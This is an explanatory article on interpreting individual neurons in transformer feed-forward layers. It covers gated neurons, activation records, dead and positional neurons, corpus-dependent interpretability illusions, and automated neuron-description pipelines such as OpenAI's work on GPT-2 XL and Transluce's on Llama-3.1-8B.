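# Interpreting individual neurons in transformer feed-forward layers: methods and limits

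## What a neuron in a feed-forward layer is

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Nearly all current ones are transformers, a design from 2017 that stacks dozens of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward layer, also called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). The feed-forward layer contains thousands of small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in a vector and computes a single number from it, called its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector of its own by that number and adds the result to the model's running computation.

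Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behavior by its internal workings, and neurons are an obvious place to begin because they are already part of the model. Each neuron has a layer and an index, and anyone who can download a model can record its neurons' activations. Researchers have disagreed for years over whether neurons are also a good unit of explanation, and part of that disagreement depends on what a neuron computes.

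Describing a neuron requires the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The dot product is positive when the vectors point in roughly the same direction, negative when they point in opposite directions, and zero when they are perpendicular.

### Tokens and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first swaps each token for a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the case of Qwen3-8B, according to the configuration file that Qwen, the model's developer, publishes. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the rule for one layer as

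new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

The running sum at each token is called the residual stream. Each layer can only add to it, although a layer can cancel something already present by adding its opposite. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix called the unembedding to get a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher predicted probability that the token comes next.

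Attention routes information across tokens, while the feed-forward layer, or MLP, transforms each token position independently (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*). In the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", information about Dallas can reach the position of "is" only through attention. The feed-forward layer at "is" can then use that information, but it has no access to the other positions. Each activation therefore belongs to one neuron at one token, and a passage of 500 tokens yields 500 activations for every neuron.

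### The layer as a sum over neurons

In its original form, a feed-forward layer takes a vector x, which is a rescaled copy of the residual stream at one token, and multiplies it by a matrix to get a longer vector, the hidden layer. It then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry separately. The classic choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Finally, it multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection, to return it to the width of the residual stream.

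A neuron is one entry of that hidden layer, and its activation is the entry's value after the nonlinearity and before the down-projection. Grouping the arithmetic by neuron gives

feed-forward output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, where aᵢ = f(kᵢ · x)

Here kᵢ is the vector of input weights for neuron i, f is the nonlinearity, aᵢ is the activation, and vᵢ is the neuron's output vector, a slice of the down-projection. The sum is exact because it is the same multiplication in a different order. Some models also add constant bias terms, which *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) includes in its version of the formula. The output bias doesn't belong to any neuron. Training fixes kᵢ and vᵢ, so only aᵢ changes from one token to the next, and the neuron can change the residual stream only along the line of vᵢ.

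### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) largely started the practice of reading this sum neuron by neuron, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They began by noting that feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, while most research had focused on attention. The formula above is almost the same as that of a neural memory, an older device that stores pairs of vectors called keys and values. The memory compares an input with each key and returns a sum of the values, weighted by how well each key matches. In a transformer, kᵢ is the key and vᵢ is the value. The only difference is that the weights in a neural memory must sum to one, while those in a feed-forward layer don't have to, so any number of neurons can be strongly active together.

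If the analogy holds, each key should match a recognisable pattern in text. Geva and colleagues tested this on a model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons each (65,536 in all). They sampled 10 neurons per layer. For each of the 160 neurons, they computed the activation on every prefix of every training sentence ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest values. Graduate students in natural language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

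They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fit at least one pattern. In layers 1 to 9, the patterns were mostly shallow, such as prefixes that all end in "substitutes". From layer 10 on, the patterns were more often about meaning. For example, one neuron in the last layer fired on text about television shows.

This is decent evidence that strong activations are not random, but only one person annotated each neuron, and the 25 prefixes are a tiny fraction of the training corpus, chosen from the neuron's strongest responses. The neurons also averaged 3.6 patterns each, so the typical neuron in the sample did not have a single meaning.

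The results for the value side were weaker. Geva and colleagues multiplied each output vector by the model's output embeddings to find its highest-scoring token, then compared that token with the one that followed the neuron's top prefix. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. In higher layers, agreement rose to 3.5%, which is small but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing.

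A single neuron usually does not determine the layer's output. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons were active, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it.

### Gated neurons and their two poles

Most current models use a different feed-forward layer, in which each neuron has two sets of input weights instead of one and multiplies their results together. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) compared several versions of this design. With model size and computation held equal, the GEGLU and SwiGLU versions predicted held-out text best, though Shazeer had no explanation for why. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen later used SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026).

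The activation of a SwiGLU neuron is

a = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

and the neuron still adds a times its output vector to the residual stream. Papers differ over the names. The up vector also goes by "input" or "linear input", and Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, describe the gate and up vectors as two "readers" and the output vector as the "writer". SiLU (or Swish) is a smooth relative of ReLU: SiLU(z) is z divided by 1 + e⁻ᶻ. For large positive z it is close to z, and for large negative z it is close to zero. In between it dips slightly below zero, never further than about −0.28.

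A small example shows how the second factor changes a neuron's output. Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, and the neuron has the gate vector (1, 0), the up vector (0.5, −1) and the output vector (0, 3). On the input (2, −1), the gate value is 2, and SiLU(2) is about 1.76. The up value is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × (−1) = 2. The activation is therefore about 3.52, and the neuron adds about (0, 10.6) to the residual stream. On the input (2, 3), the gate value is still 2, but the up value is 1 − 3 = −2. The activation is therefore about −3.52, and the neuron adds about (0, −10.6), the opposite of its first output. The table also includes two inputs for which the gate is closed, meaning that the gate value is negative.

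| Input x | gate · x | SiLU(gate · x) | up · x | Activation | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −1) | 2 | 1.76 | 2 | 3.52 | (0, 10.6) |
| (2, 3) | 2 | 1.76 | −2 | −3.52 | (0, −10.6) |
| (−2, −3) | −2 | −0.24 | 2 | −0.48 | (0, −1.4) |
| (−2, 1) | −2 | −0.24 | −2 | 0.48 | (0, 1.4) |

A ReLU neuron is either off or on, but a gated neuron can have a strong positive or a strong negative activation. The two have opposite effects, and the inputs that cause one may be unrelated to the inputs that cause the other. According to Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, one of the most important properties for understanding gated neurons is that the same neuron adds or subtracts its output vector depending on context. Researchers now often treat the two signs, or poles, as separate things to explain. Arora and colleagues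 include the sign in a neuron's name, so L23/N8079- is the negative pole of neuron 8079 in layer 23.

Which of a neuron's poles is positive is arbitrary and depends on training. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both the up vector and the output vector leaves the neuron's effect unchanged. In the example, flipping them to (−0.5, 1) and (0, −3) changes the activation on (2, −1) from 3.52 to −3.52, but the neuron still adds (0, 10.6). A tool that records only positive activations therefore misses what the neuron does at one pole, and which pole it misses is arbitrary.

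The scale of a neuron's activations is also arbitrary. Doubling its up vector and halving its output vector doubles every activation without changing the model's behavior. An activation of 3.5 in one neuron is therefore not comparable with 3.5 in another unless one also considers the lengths of their output vectors.

Some neurons in real models have their important effects when their activations are negative. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes one such neuron, number 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It promotes the token "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about the writer of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector. The existing automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention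 John.

### Why the neuron axes are special

A hidden layer of 12,288 neurons can be treated as a space with 12,288 axes, one per neuron. A rotated set of axes would describe the same space, which raises the question of why the neurons' axes deserve more attention.

Rotating the hidden layer changes the network because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately. If two neurons have the values 1 and −1 before a ReLU, the ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). On axes at 45 degrees to the original ones, the same point has coordinates (1.41, 0). ReLU leaves those coordinates unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The same holds in a gated layer, where both the SiLU and the multiplication work entry by entry.

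Nothing comparable fixes the coordinates of the layer's output. If one rotates the residual stream and adjusts every matrix that takes input from it or adds to it, the rotations cancel and the model computes exactly what it did before. (The normalisation step has a separate scale for each coordinate, but one can first fold those scales into the neighbouring matrices.) The architecture therefore gives no reason to expect a single coordinate of the residual stream to mean anything by itself.

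A basis whose axes the architecture singles out is called a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues define it as one where the architecture "encourages" features to line up with the axes. Because the architecture only encourages this alignment, a privileged basis is a reason to look at individual neurons but doesn't guarantee that each will make sense.

Earlier comparisons often treated the coordinates of the layer's output, rather than its activations, as the "neurons". On a grammar task in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues could account for the model's choices with roughly a hundredth as many units when they used activations instead of outputs. They suggest that the activations' privileged basis may explain the difference.

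### How many neurons there are

The number of feed-forward neurons in a model is the number of layers times the width of each feed-forward hidden layer. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) gives a total of 458,752 for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 12,288, or 442,368 neurons. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, shows the effects of pushing each of Qwen3-8B's neurons up and then down, so it has 884,736 cases.

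Larger models can have millions of feed-forward neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Llama-3.1-70B as having 80 layers with 28,672 neurons each, or about 2.3 million in total. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also counts units inside the attention blocks as neurons, so totals from different papers may not match.

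Many of the largest models replace the single feed-forward layer with a mixture of experts, which consists of many smaller feed-forward networks and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, has 512 experts in such a layer and uses 10 per token, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Qwen3.8* (2026). Neurons in the experts that the router doesn't pick do nothing for that token. Some designs add a shared expert that processes every token.

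### Polysemantic neurons and learned features

A polysemantic neuron fires on several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. The best-known case, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The superposition hypothesis tries to explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated features. It holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a plane can have only two mutually perpendicular directions, but three features can be represented by directions 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present at a time, a ReLU can remove the interference between them. On this view, the meaningful units are directions that involve many neurons.

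A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network for finding such directions. Researchers train it to reconstruct a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionaries that Arora and colleagues used for comparison were eight times as wide as the vectors they reconstructed. A transcoder uses a similar dictionary to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, so it stands in for the layer's computation. Both are approximations, and whatever they fail to reproduce remains as an error term.

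## Recording when neurons fire

To learn what a neuron responds to, researchers run a large amount of text through the model and save passages with the neuron's activation at each token, called activation records. Later work relies on written descriptions of neurons that come mostly from these records, so the descriptions usually omit anything missing from the records.

### Making a record

The first step is to pick a corpus, the text to run through the model. The model's own training data would be the obvious choice, but most developers don't publish it. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) used OLMo-7B for *GLUScope* partly because its training data is public. They ran it on a random sample of just over 20 million tokens from Dolma, a public corpus for training language models.

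Meta has not released Llama's training data, so people who study Llama need a substitute. *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons*, a post on LessWrong, describes running Llama 3 8B on educational web pages. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B for the research group Transluce, using a large set of chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text. They limited every passage to 95 tokens and put the model's standard 30-token chat header before the web text too, so each web passage was formatted as a user's message. This suits a chat model, but the records contain nothing about how a neuron behaves deep in a long document.

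The program then runs the model on the corpus and, in each layer, copies the input to the down-projection, a vector with one entry per neuron. In most open-source code this takes a few lines, because the down-projection is a separate module and a small function called a hook can copy its input. Copying its output instead would give coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons. In a gated layer, you can't tell from the copied number alone whether the gate was open, so Gerstner and Schütze save the gate and up values too.

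Recording activations in very large models takes more engineering. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes adding activation capture to an inference server, the software that runs a model for its users. This let Goodfire apply its methods to Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in one overnight run.

The next step is to choose which passages to keep. The strongest ones are easy to find, because the program keeps a short list for each neuron and replaces the weakest entry whenever a stronger one turns up. A gated neuron needs two lists, one for its most positive activations and one for its most negative. Choi and colleagues found a neuron whose most positive activations came on phrases like "Eastern Sierra" and "east coast", while its most negative ones came on passages about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. A reader with only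 the positive list would miss the neuron's response to the Pacific Northwest.

Random passages also matter, because they show when the neuron doesn't fire. If all of a neuron's strongest passages are about tennis, it might respond to tennis or to sport in general, and only passages about other sports can show which. But neurons fire rarely, so a random sample may contain no passage that makes a given neuron fire, as Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* points out. Passages from the middle of the activation range partly solve this problem, but selecting them takes more work, because the program first needs the distribution of the neuron's activations.

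### What a stored record contains

OpenAI's *Automated interpretability* (2023), the code and data behind a project on GPT-2 XL, includes all of these kinds of passage. GPT-2 XL is an older model with 307,200 neurons. Each neuron has its own file, indexed by layer number and neuron number. The file holds a NeuronRecord object, which contains the neuron's top-activating passages, random samples from several quantiles of its activation range, a completely random sample, and some basic statistics. Each passage is a sequence of tokens with the neuron's activation at each one. For an invented neuron that fires on weather words, a passage might pair "the", "weather", "was" and "bad" with the values 0.0, 6.1, 0.2 and 1.4.

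The same project shows why a record should also identify the model, the corpus and the code. In August 2023, OpenAI reported that a bug had made its software run GPT-2 with an optimized version of the model's nonlinearity, GELU, instead of the original. The model's behavior was almost the same, but the stored activations were wrong. For GPT-2 Small, the median error was 0.009, and one activation in a thousand was off by 0.17 or more. Errors of that size hardly change which passages rank highest, but they could matter to anyone studying weak activations.

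### Why records are samples

Keeping every activation is rarely practical. At two bytes per activation, a single token in Llama-3.1-8B produces about 0.9 megabytes of data. For a corpus of 10 billion tokens, the total is

458,752 neurons × 10,000,000,000 tokens × 2 bytes ≈ 9.2 petabytes

The corpus itself, stored as token numbers of four bytes each, would take only 40 gigabytes. Most projects therefore keep samples and summaries.

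*exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* recorded neuron activations on 4 million segments of 128 tokens each. To save memory, it ranked the segments by the activation at a single token, the 96th, and kept the top 32 for every neuron. During the run, it stored only each segment's position in the corpus, not its text. The run took about 12 hours on one GPU and produced more than 14 million snippets.

Those 32 snippets are the top 0.0008% of the segments. The run kept only the highest activations, so the neurons' negative poles are missing. The published snippets start 32 tokens before the token of interest, but attention can bring in information from any of the 95 tokens the model had processed by that point. A snippet would therefore omit a name 60 tokens earlier, even if that name made the neuron fire.

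### Strong activations and the rest of the range

Many projects keep only the strongest passages. Whether that is enough depends on how much of a neuron's work happens at weaker activations.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set each neuron in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to zero in turn, recorded how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed on each image, and calculated what share of the total change came from those images.

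| Images that activate the neuron most | Share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The images that activate a neuron most strongly matter more than the average image, but most of the neuron's effect comes from images that activate it less. Those images can also show a different subject. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals.

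In language models, a neuron's influence may be concentrated in its extreme activations. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the company Goodfire, 2026) reports that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exert most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd. That is much more concentrated than in ResNet-50, though the two studies differ in model, type of data and way of measuring. Even so, the result doesn't justify keeping only a handful of passages. In a corpus of 10 billion tokens, the top 3% of a neuron's activations is 300 million tokens, and the 20 or 32 strongest are a tiny and unusual part of that.

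Choi and colleagues kept only each neuron's top-activating passages because earlier work had found them useful. But the behavior they wanted to understand sometimes depended on neurons with weaker activations, and their descriptions might not cover those cases.

In gated neurons, a weak activation may be a distinct kind of event. When the gate and up values are both negative, the activation is positive but usually small. Gerstner and Schütze therefore keep separate lists for the four combinations of signs. For one neuron in OLMo-7B's last layer, the largest positive activations occur when both values are positive, and they have no obvious pattern. The strongest is on the word "door" and the next is on the end of "volcanoes". A list of the largest activations would miss the neuron's only role that makes sense, which appears when both values are negative. In that case, the neuron tends to fire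 where "again" is a plausible next word, for example after "once", and it makes "again" more likely.

### Frequencies, dead neurons and simple detectors

Records of when a neuron fires are informative even before anyone writes a description of the neuron. The simplest statistic is firing frequency, the share of tokens on which a neuron is active. It is easiest to define in a model with ReLU, where an inactive neuron has an activation of exactly zero.

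Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, recorded whether each neuron in Meta's OPT models fired, but not how strongly. The models range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The researchers loaded one layer at a time, so they could process even the largest model on a single GPU.

Voita and colleagues first looked for dead neurons, which never fired in a sample of more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia text, code, mathematics, law, medical abstracts and other material. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were dead. Dead neurons were common only in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. The researchers suggest that early layers deal with shallow patterns such as individual words, and that these are few enough for a large model to give many of them their own neurons. This explanation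 fits the data, but they didn't test it directly.

A neuron that looks dead may just fire rarely, as Voita and colleagues acknowledge. If firings were independent, a neuron that fires once per 20 million tokens on average would have about a 37% chance of never firing in a sample of 20 million tokens. A neuron that fires only on a kind of text missing from the sample would look dead however large the sample was. The number of dead neurons also depends on the architecture. The 350-million-parameter OPT model had none, and it differs from the other OPT models in applying normalization after each block instead of before.

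Among the live neurons in the first half of the network, Voita and colleagues found many that act as detectors for particular tokens. To qualify, a neuron had to fire on at least 95% of the occurrences of each of its tokens, and those tokens, at most five of them, had to account for at least 95% of its firings. One such neuron in the largest model responded to "weather" and "Weather", with or without a space in front. That model had 5,351 token detectors, which together covered more than 10,000 tokens. Each layer mostly covered tokens that earlier layers had not. Still, the detectors are only about 0.2% of the model's roughly 2.4 million neurons, so simple rules of this kind explain very few of them. (The criteria are strict, and other neurons respond to specific pairs or triples of tokens.)

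The public dataset *pythia 12b neuron dataset examples*, which records activations from another model, includes a case where a neuron's activation depends on a single token. In the two strongest records for the first neuron in the first layer, the neuron fires on the token "Tri", which opens the passage in one and follows "the Arc de" in the other. Its activation is the same in both, 2.478516, because Pythia's first feed-forward layer runs in parallel with the first attention block and so receives no information about earlier tokens.

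Some neurons respond to position instead of content. Voita and colleagues measured this by mutual information, which here is a measure of how much a token's position reveals about whether the neuron fires there:

I = (1/T) Σₚ [ fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f)) ]

T is the number of positions (2,048 in their tests), fₚ is how often the neuron fires at position p, and f is how often it fires overall. If a neuron fires equally often at every position, I is zero. If it always fires in the first half of the text and never in the second, I is about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Voita and colleagues counted a neuron as positional if I was above 0.05.

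In the second layer of the smallest model, ten positional neurons together covered the full range of positions, each firing in its own set of ranges. Models with 6.7 billion or more parameters had no neurons with this repeating pattern, although they had other positional neurons. The threshold probably misses some neurons whose firing is fully determined by position. For example, a neuron that always fires at the first ten positions and never anywhere else has a score of only about 0.03. Positional neurons are also a problem for the view of feed-forward layers as key-value memories, because their keys don't match any pattern in the text.

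These counts don't carry over to the gated models that are now standard. A SwiGLU neuron's activation is almost never exactly zero, so counting dead neurons requires a threshold for what counts as firing. No single threshold suits every neuron, because the scale of a neuron's activations is arbitrary. Gerstner and Schütze instead count how often each combination of signs occurs. Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations among the neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's experts on each pass, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. This is evidence that most activations matter little on any given token. The weakest activations belong to different neurons on different tokens, so the result doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are dead.

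### How the choice of corpus can mislead

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known warning about activation records. BERT is an early transformer that produces vectors for text instead of continuing it. The researchers ran it on 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each unit they studied, they looked at the ten sentences from a source that activated it most.

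The top sentences for unit 221 had a different theme in each source. On the Quora questions, they were questions about the meaning of songs, such as Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill". On the question-answering dataset, they described events on particular dates, including a battle in 1940 and plans for a football stadium in 2006. In the novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Anyone who had used only one of these sources would have reached a clear and confident interpretation of the unit without seeing that it depended on the source.

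To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a unit, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary weighted mixture of all the units), or random sentences. The annotators knew the sentences' source, but not whether they were random or top sentences.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
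|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Across the four sources, each unit had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The high figure for random directions is just as troubling. There is no reason to think a random direction means anything, but its top sentences looked as orderly as a unit's.

Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons, besides annotator error. The four sources occupy different regions of BERT's vector space, so moving along the same direction leads to different kinds of text in each. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble each other.

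Pooling the sources into one large corpus may not help, so it is safer to keep a separate list of top sentences for each source. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared sources two at a time, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one source had a higher activation than every top sentence from the other, so a pooled list of ten would contain nothing from the second source.

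The study is small, and its units are coordinates of the vector that BERT's final layer produces for a whole sentence, not feed-forward neurons. No nonlinearity acts on these coordinates individually, so there was less reason to expect them to beat random directions, and the tie between the two is weak evidence about feed-forward neurons. The effect of the corpus should be more general, since the top passages for any kind of unit can only come from the text that researchers chose to run through the model.

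The same concern came up again in November 2026. Four days after Goodfire published its results on Qwen, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praised the work but asked what text it was based on. The post argues that interpretability should help to explain and predict surprising behavior, so its methods need to work in unfamiliar situations and not only on ordinary text. It asks for tests on several kinds of input:

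- prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn on the spot, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- gibberish
- glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that cause strange behavior
- system prompts and the "constitutions" that developers write to shape a model's character
- jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training

The post contains no experiments, so it provides no evidence that neurons behave differently on such text. But the request is reasonable, particularly for jailbreaks, because people checking a model's safety care about inputs that are rare in ordinary web text.

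Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire used their descriptions of neurons to write text that made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Even a corpus that large, then, may not contain the inputs that a neuron responds to most. The result also supports the descriptions, because they worked on text from outside the corpus. It doesn't establish how well they work on jailbreaks or gibberish, which differ from ordinary text in other ways.

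### Public collections

Several groups have published records of when neurons fire, so a researcher can often look up a neuron without running the model. These records differ a good deal in what they include.

| Collection | Model | What it stores |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 XL | Top passages, samples from several quantiles, random passages, statistics and descriptions |
| *pythia 12b neuron dataset examples* | Pythia-12B | Up to 64 ranked examples per neuron, each with 16 tokens and the position of the activation |
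| *exploring llama 3 8b mlp neurons* | Llama-3-8B | The 32 strongest snippets per neuron, 64 tokens each |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Descriptions of both poles of every neuron, drawn from the strongest passages |
| Gerstner and Schütze | OLMo-7B | Frequencies, averages and 16 extreme examples for each combination of signs |

The largest public collection is Neuronpedia, a website with more than five terabytes of activations, explanations and related data for dozens of models. Its pages show the passages that activate an item most strongly, the tokens it promotes and how often it is active, and visitors can test it on their own text. Most of the items are features from sparse autoencoders and similar methods, and Gerstner and Schütze note that the site is not designed mainly for neurons. The site also documents the source of its records. For example, the page for one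 GPT-2 feature lists a corpus of 24,576 prompts with 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens.

All the neuron collections in the table cover models with 12 billion parameters or fewer, none of which is a mixture of experts. Gerstner and Schütze's tool can't directly handle mixture-of-experts models. Tigges and colleagues studied one such model and published a browsable neuron atlas with their results. Firing frequencies need more careful interpretation in these models, because the router may be partly responsible when a neuron seems highly selective.

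## Describing what makes a neuron fire

Reading activation records by hand is slow. When Choi and colleagues had a human expert describe neurons for comparison with their automated method, the expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each. At that pace, describing one pole of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B would take more than 27,000 hours. Language models now write most of the descriptions and do most of the checking.

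### Explain, simulate, score

Most automated descriptions come from some version of a procedure introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023). The procedure uses three models. The subject model contains the neuron. An explainer model reads some of the neuron's activation records and writes a short description, such as "weather words". A simulator model, given only this description and a new passage, then predicts the neuron's activation at each token. If the description is good, the predictions should rise and fall with the real activations.

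The usual score is the Pearson correlation between the two. If aₜ is the real activation at token t, sₜ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √[ Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² × Σₜ (sₜ − s̄)² ]

A score of 1 means the predictions match the real values perfectly, apart from scale or a constant offset. A score near 0 means the predictions are no help. For example, suppose a neuron has the activations 2, 8, 0, 0 and 0 on the five tokens of "Heavy rain delayed the match", and a simulator predicts them from three different descriptions.

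| Token | Real activation | "Weather words" | "The word 'rain'" | "Sport" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| rain | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| delayed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Correlation | | 0.97 | 0.97 | −0.32 |

For "weather words", the averages are 2 and 3, the numerator is 60, and the sums of squares are 48 and 80, so r is 60/√3840, or about 0.97. "Sport" is clearly wrong, but "weather words" and "the word 'rain'" get the same score even though they are different descriptions of the neuron. Only other passages, such as one about snow, could distinguish them. The score therefore depends heavily on which passages are used.

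Squaring the correlation makes it easier to interpret. For a neuron with a score of 0.8, the predictions account for 64% of the variance in its activations on the scoring passages, while a score of 0.15 corresponds to about 2%.

### GPT-2 XL in 2023

Bills and colleagues described every neuron in GPT-2 XL, using GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. They ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages to find what activated each neuron, according to Bau Lab's class notes. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4 then wrote each description from five top-activating excerpts of 64 tokens each.

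Most of the descriptions scored badly; Choi and colleagues cite an average of 0.151. OpenAI reported in its announcement, which has the same title as the paper, that over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, later put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI described most of these high-scoring neurons as "not very interesting".

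Scores rose slowly with more capable explainers, though people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Larger simulators also did better, but not as well as people. Scores fell sharply as the subject model got larger, and OpenAI suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. The decline was discouraging because the models people most wanted to understand were already much larger than GPT-2 XL.

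Correlation was meant as a cheap substitute for a more direct test, ablation scoring. In that test, researchers run the subject model with the simulated activations in place of the neuron's real ones and measure how much its output probabilities change. They compare this with the change from using the neuron's average activation everywhere:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(average)

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions, averaged over tokens. If the simulated activations change the output by 0.02 and the average activation changes it by 0.05, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.05 = 0.6. Unlike correlation, this score gives most weight to the errors that most affect the model's output. But it requires many more runs of the model, so Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy. They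 also checked that people preferred the higher-scoring descriptions, because an explainer could find wording that helped the simulator but meant nothing to a human reader.

Because neurons fire so rarely, Bills and colleagues also reported "top-and-random" scores, which they calculated on a mix of random passages and the passages that activated the neuron most strongly. These scores were higher, and later projects used similar mixes.

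The team also tried describing directions instead of neurons. They started from a random direction, described it, adjusted it to fit the simulator's predictions better, and repeated this. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison is biased toward the directions because the search optimized them for this score. The result is evidence that the layer contains easily described directions, but not that the model uses them.

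OpenAI also acknowledged that the descriptions cover what text makes a neuron fire but not what effect the firing has. A neuron that fires on periods might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the description "periods" would fit either case equally well.

### Describing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B

Choi and colleagues wanted better descriptions at a lower price. Bills and colleagues had given the explainer a list of tokens, each with its activation. Choi and colleagues instead kept the passage as running text and put double braces around the tokens with high activations, which improved the scores. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because the candidate descriptions became less varied.

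Variety mattered because the method chooses among many candidates. The explainer writes several descriptions of the same pole, the simulator makes predictions from each, and the method keeps the description with the highest score. For neuron 8883 in layer 31, the strongest passages included a notice to shareholders, an entry from a bug tracker and an Italian sentence about black holes. Candidates about official documentation or reliability scored below 0.1, and one about capital letters such as "A" and "B" scored 0.28. The passages had no topic in common because the neuron was responding to spelling, and the chosen description, a list of word fragments that included "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

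The gains from extra candidate descriptions shrink quickly. Choi and colleagues therefore took the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them. Their published database contains the best of 25 descriptions from the fine-tuned model for each pole of every neuron.

Scoring so many candidate descriptions also required a cheap simulator, so the team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict activations directly on a scale from 0 to 10. The whole project cost about $21,000, or $0.046 per neuron. Roughly three-quarters of the money went on writing the descriptions and the rest on simulation. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated an even lower price for sparse autoencoder features, at $1,300 for 1.5 million features of GPT-2, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods. Cost is no longer the main obstacle to describing every unit in a model of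 this size.

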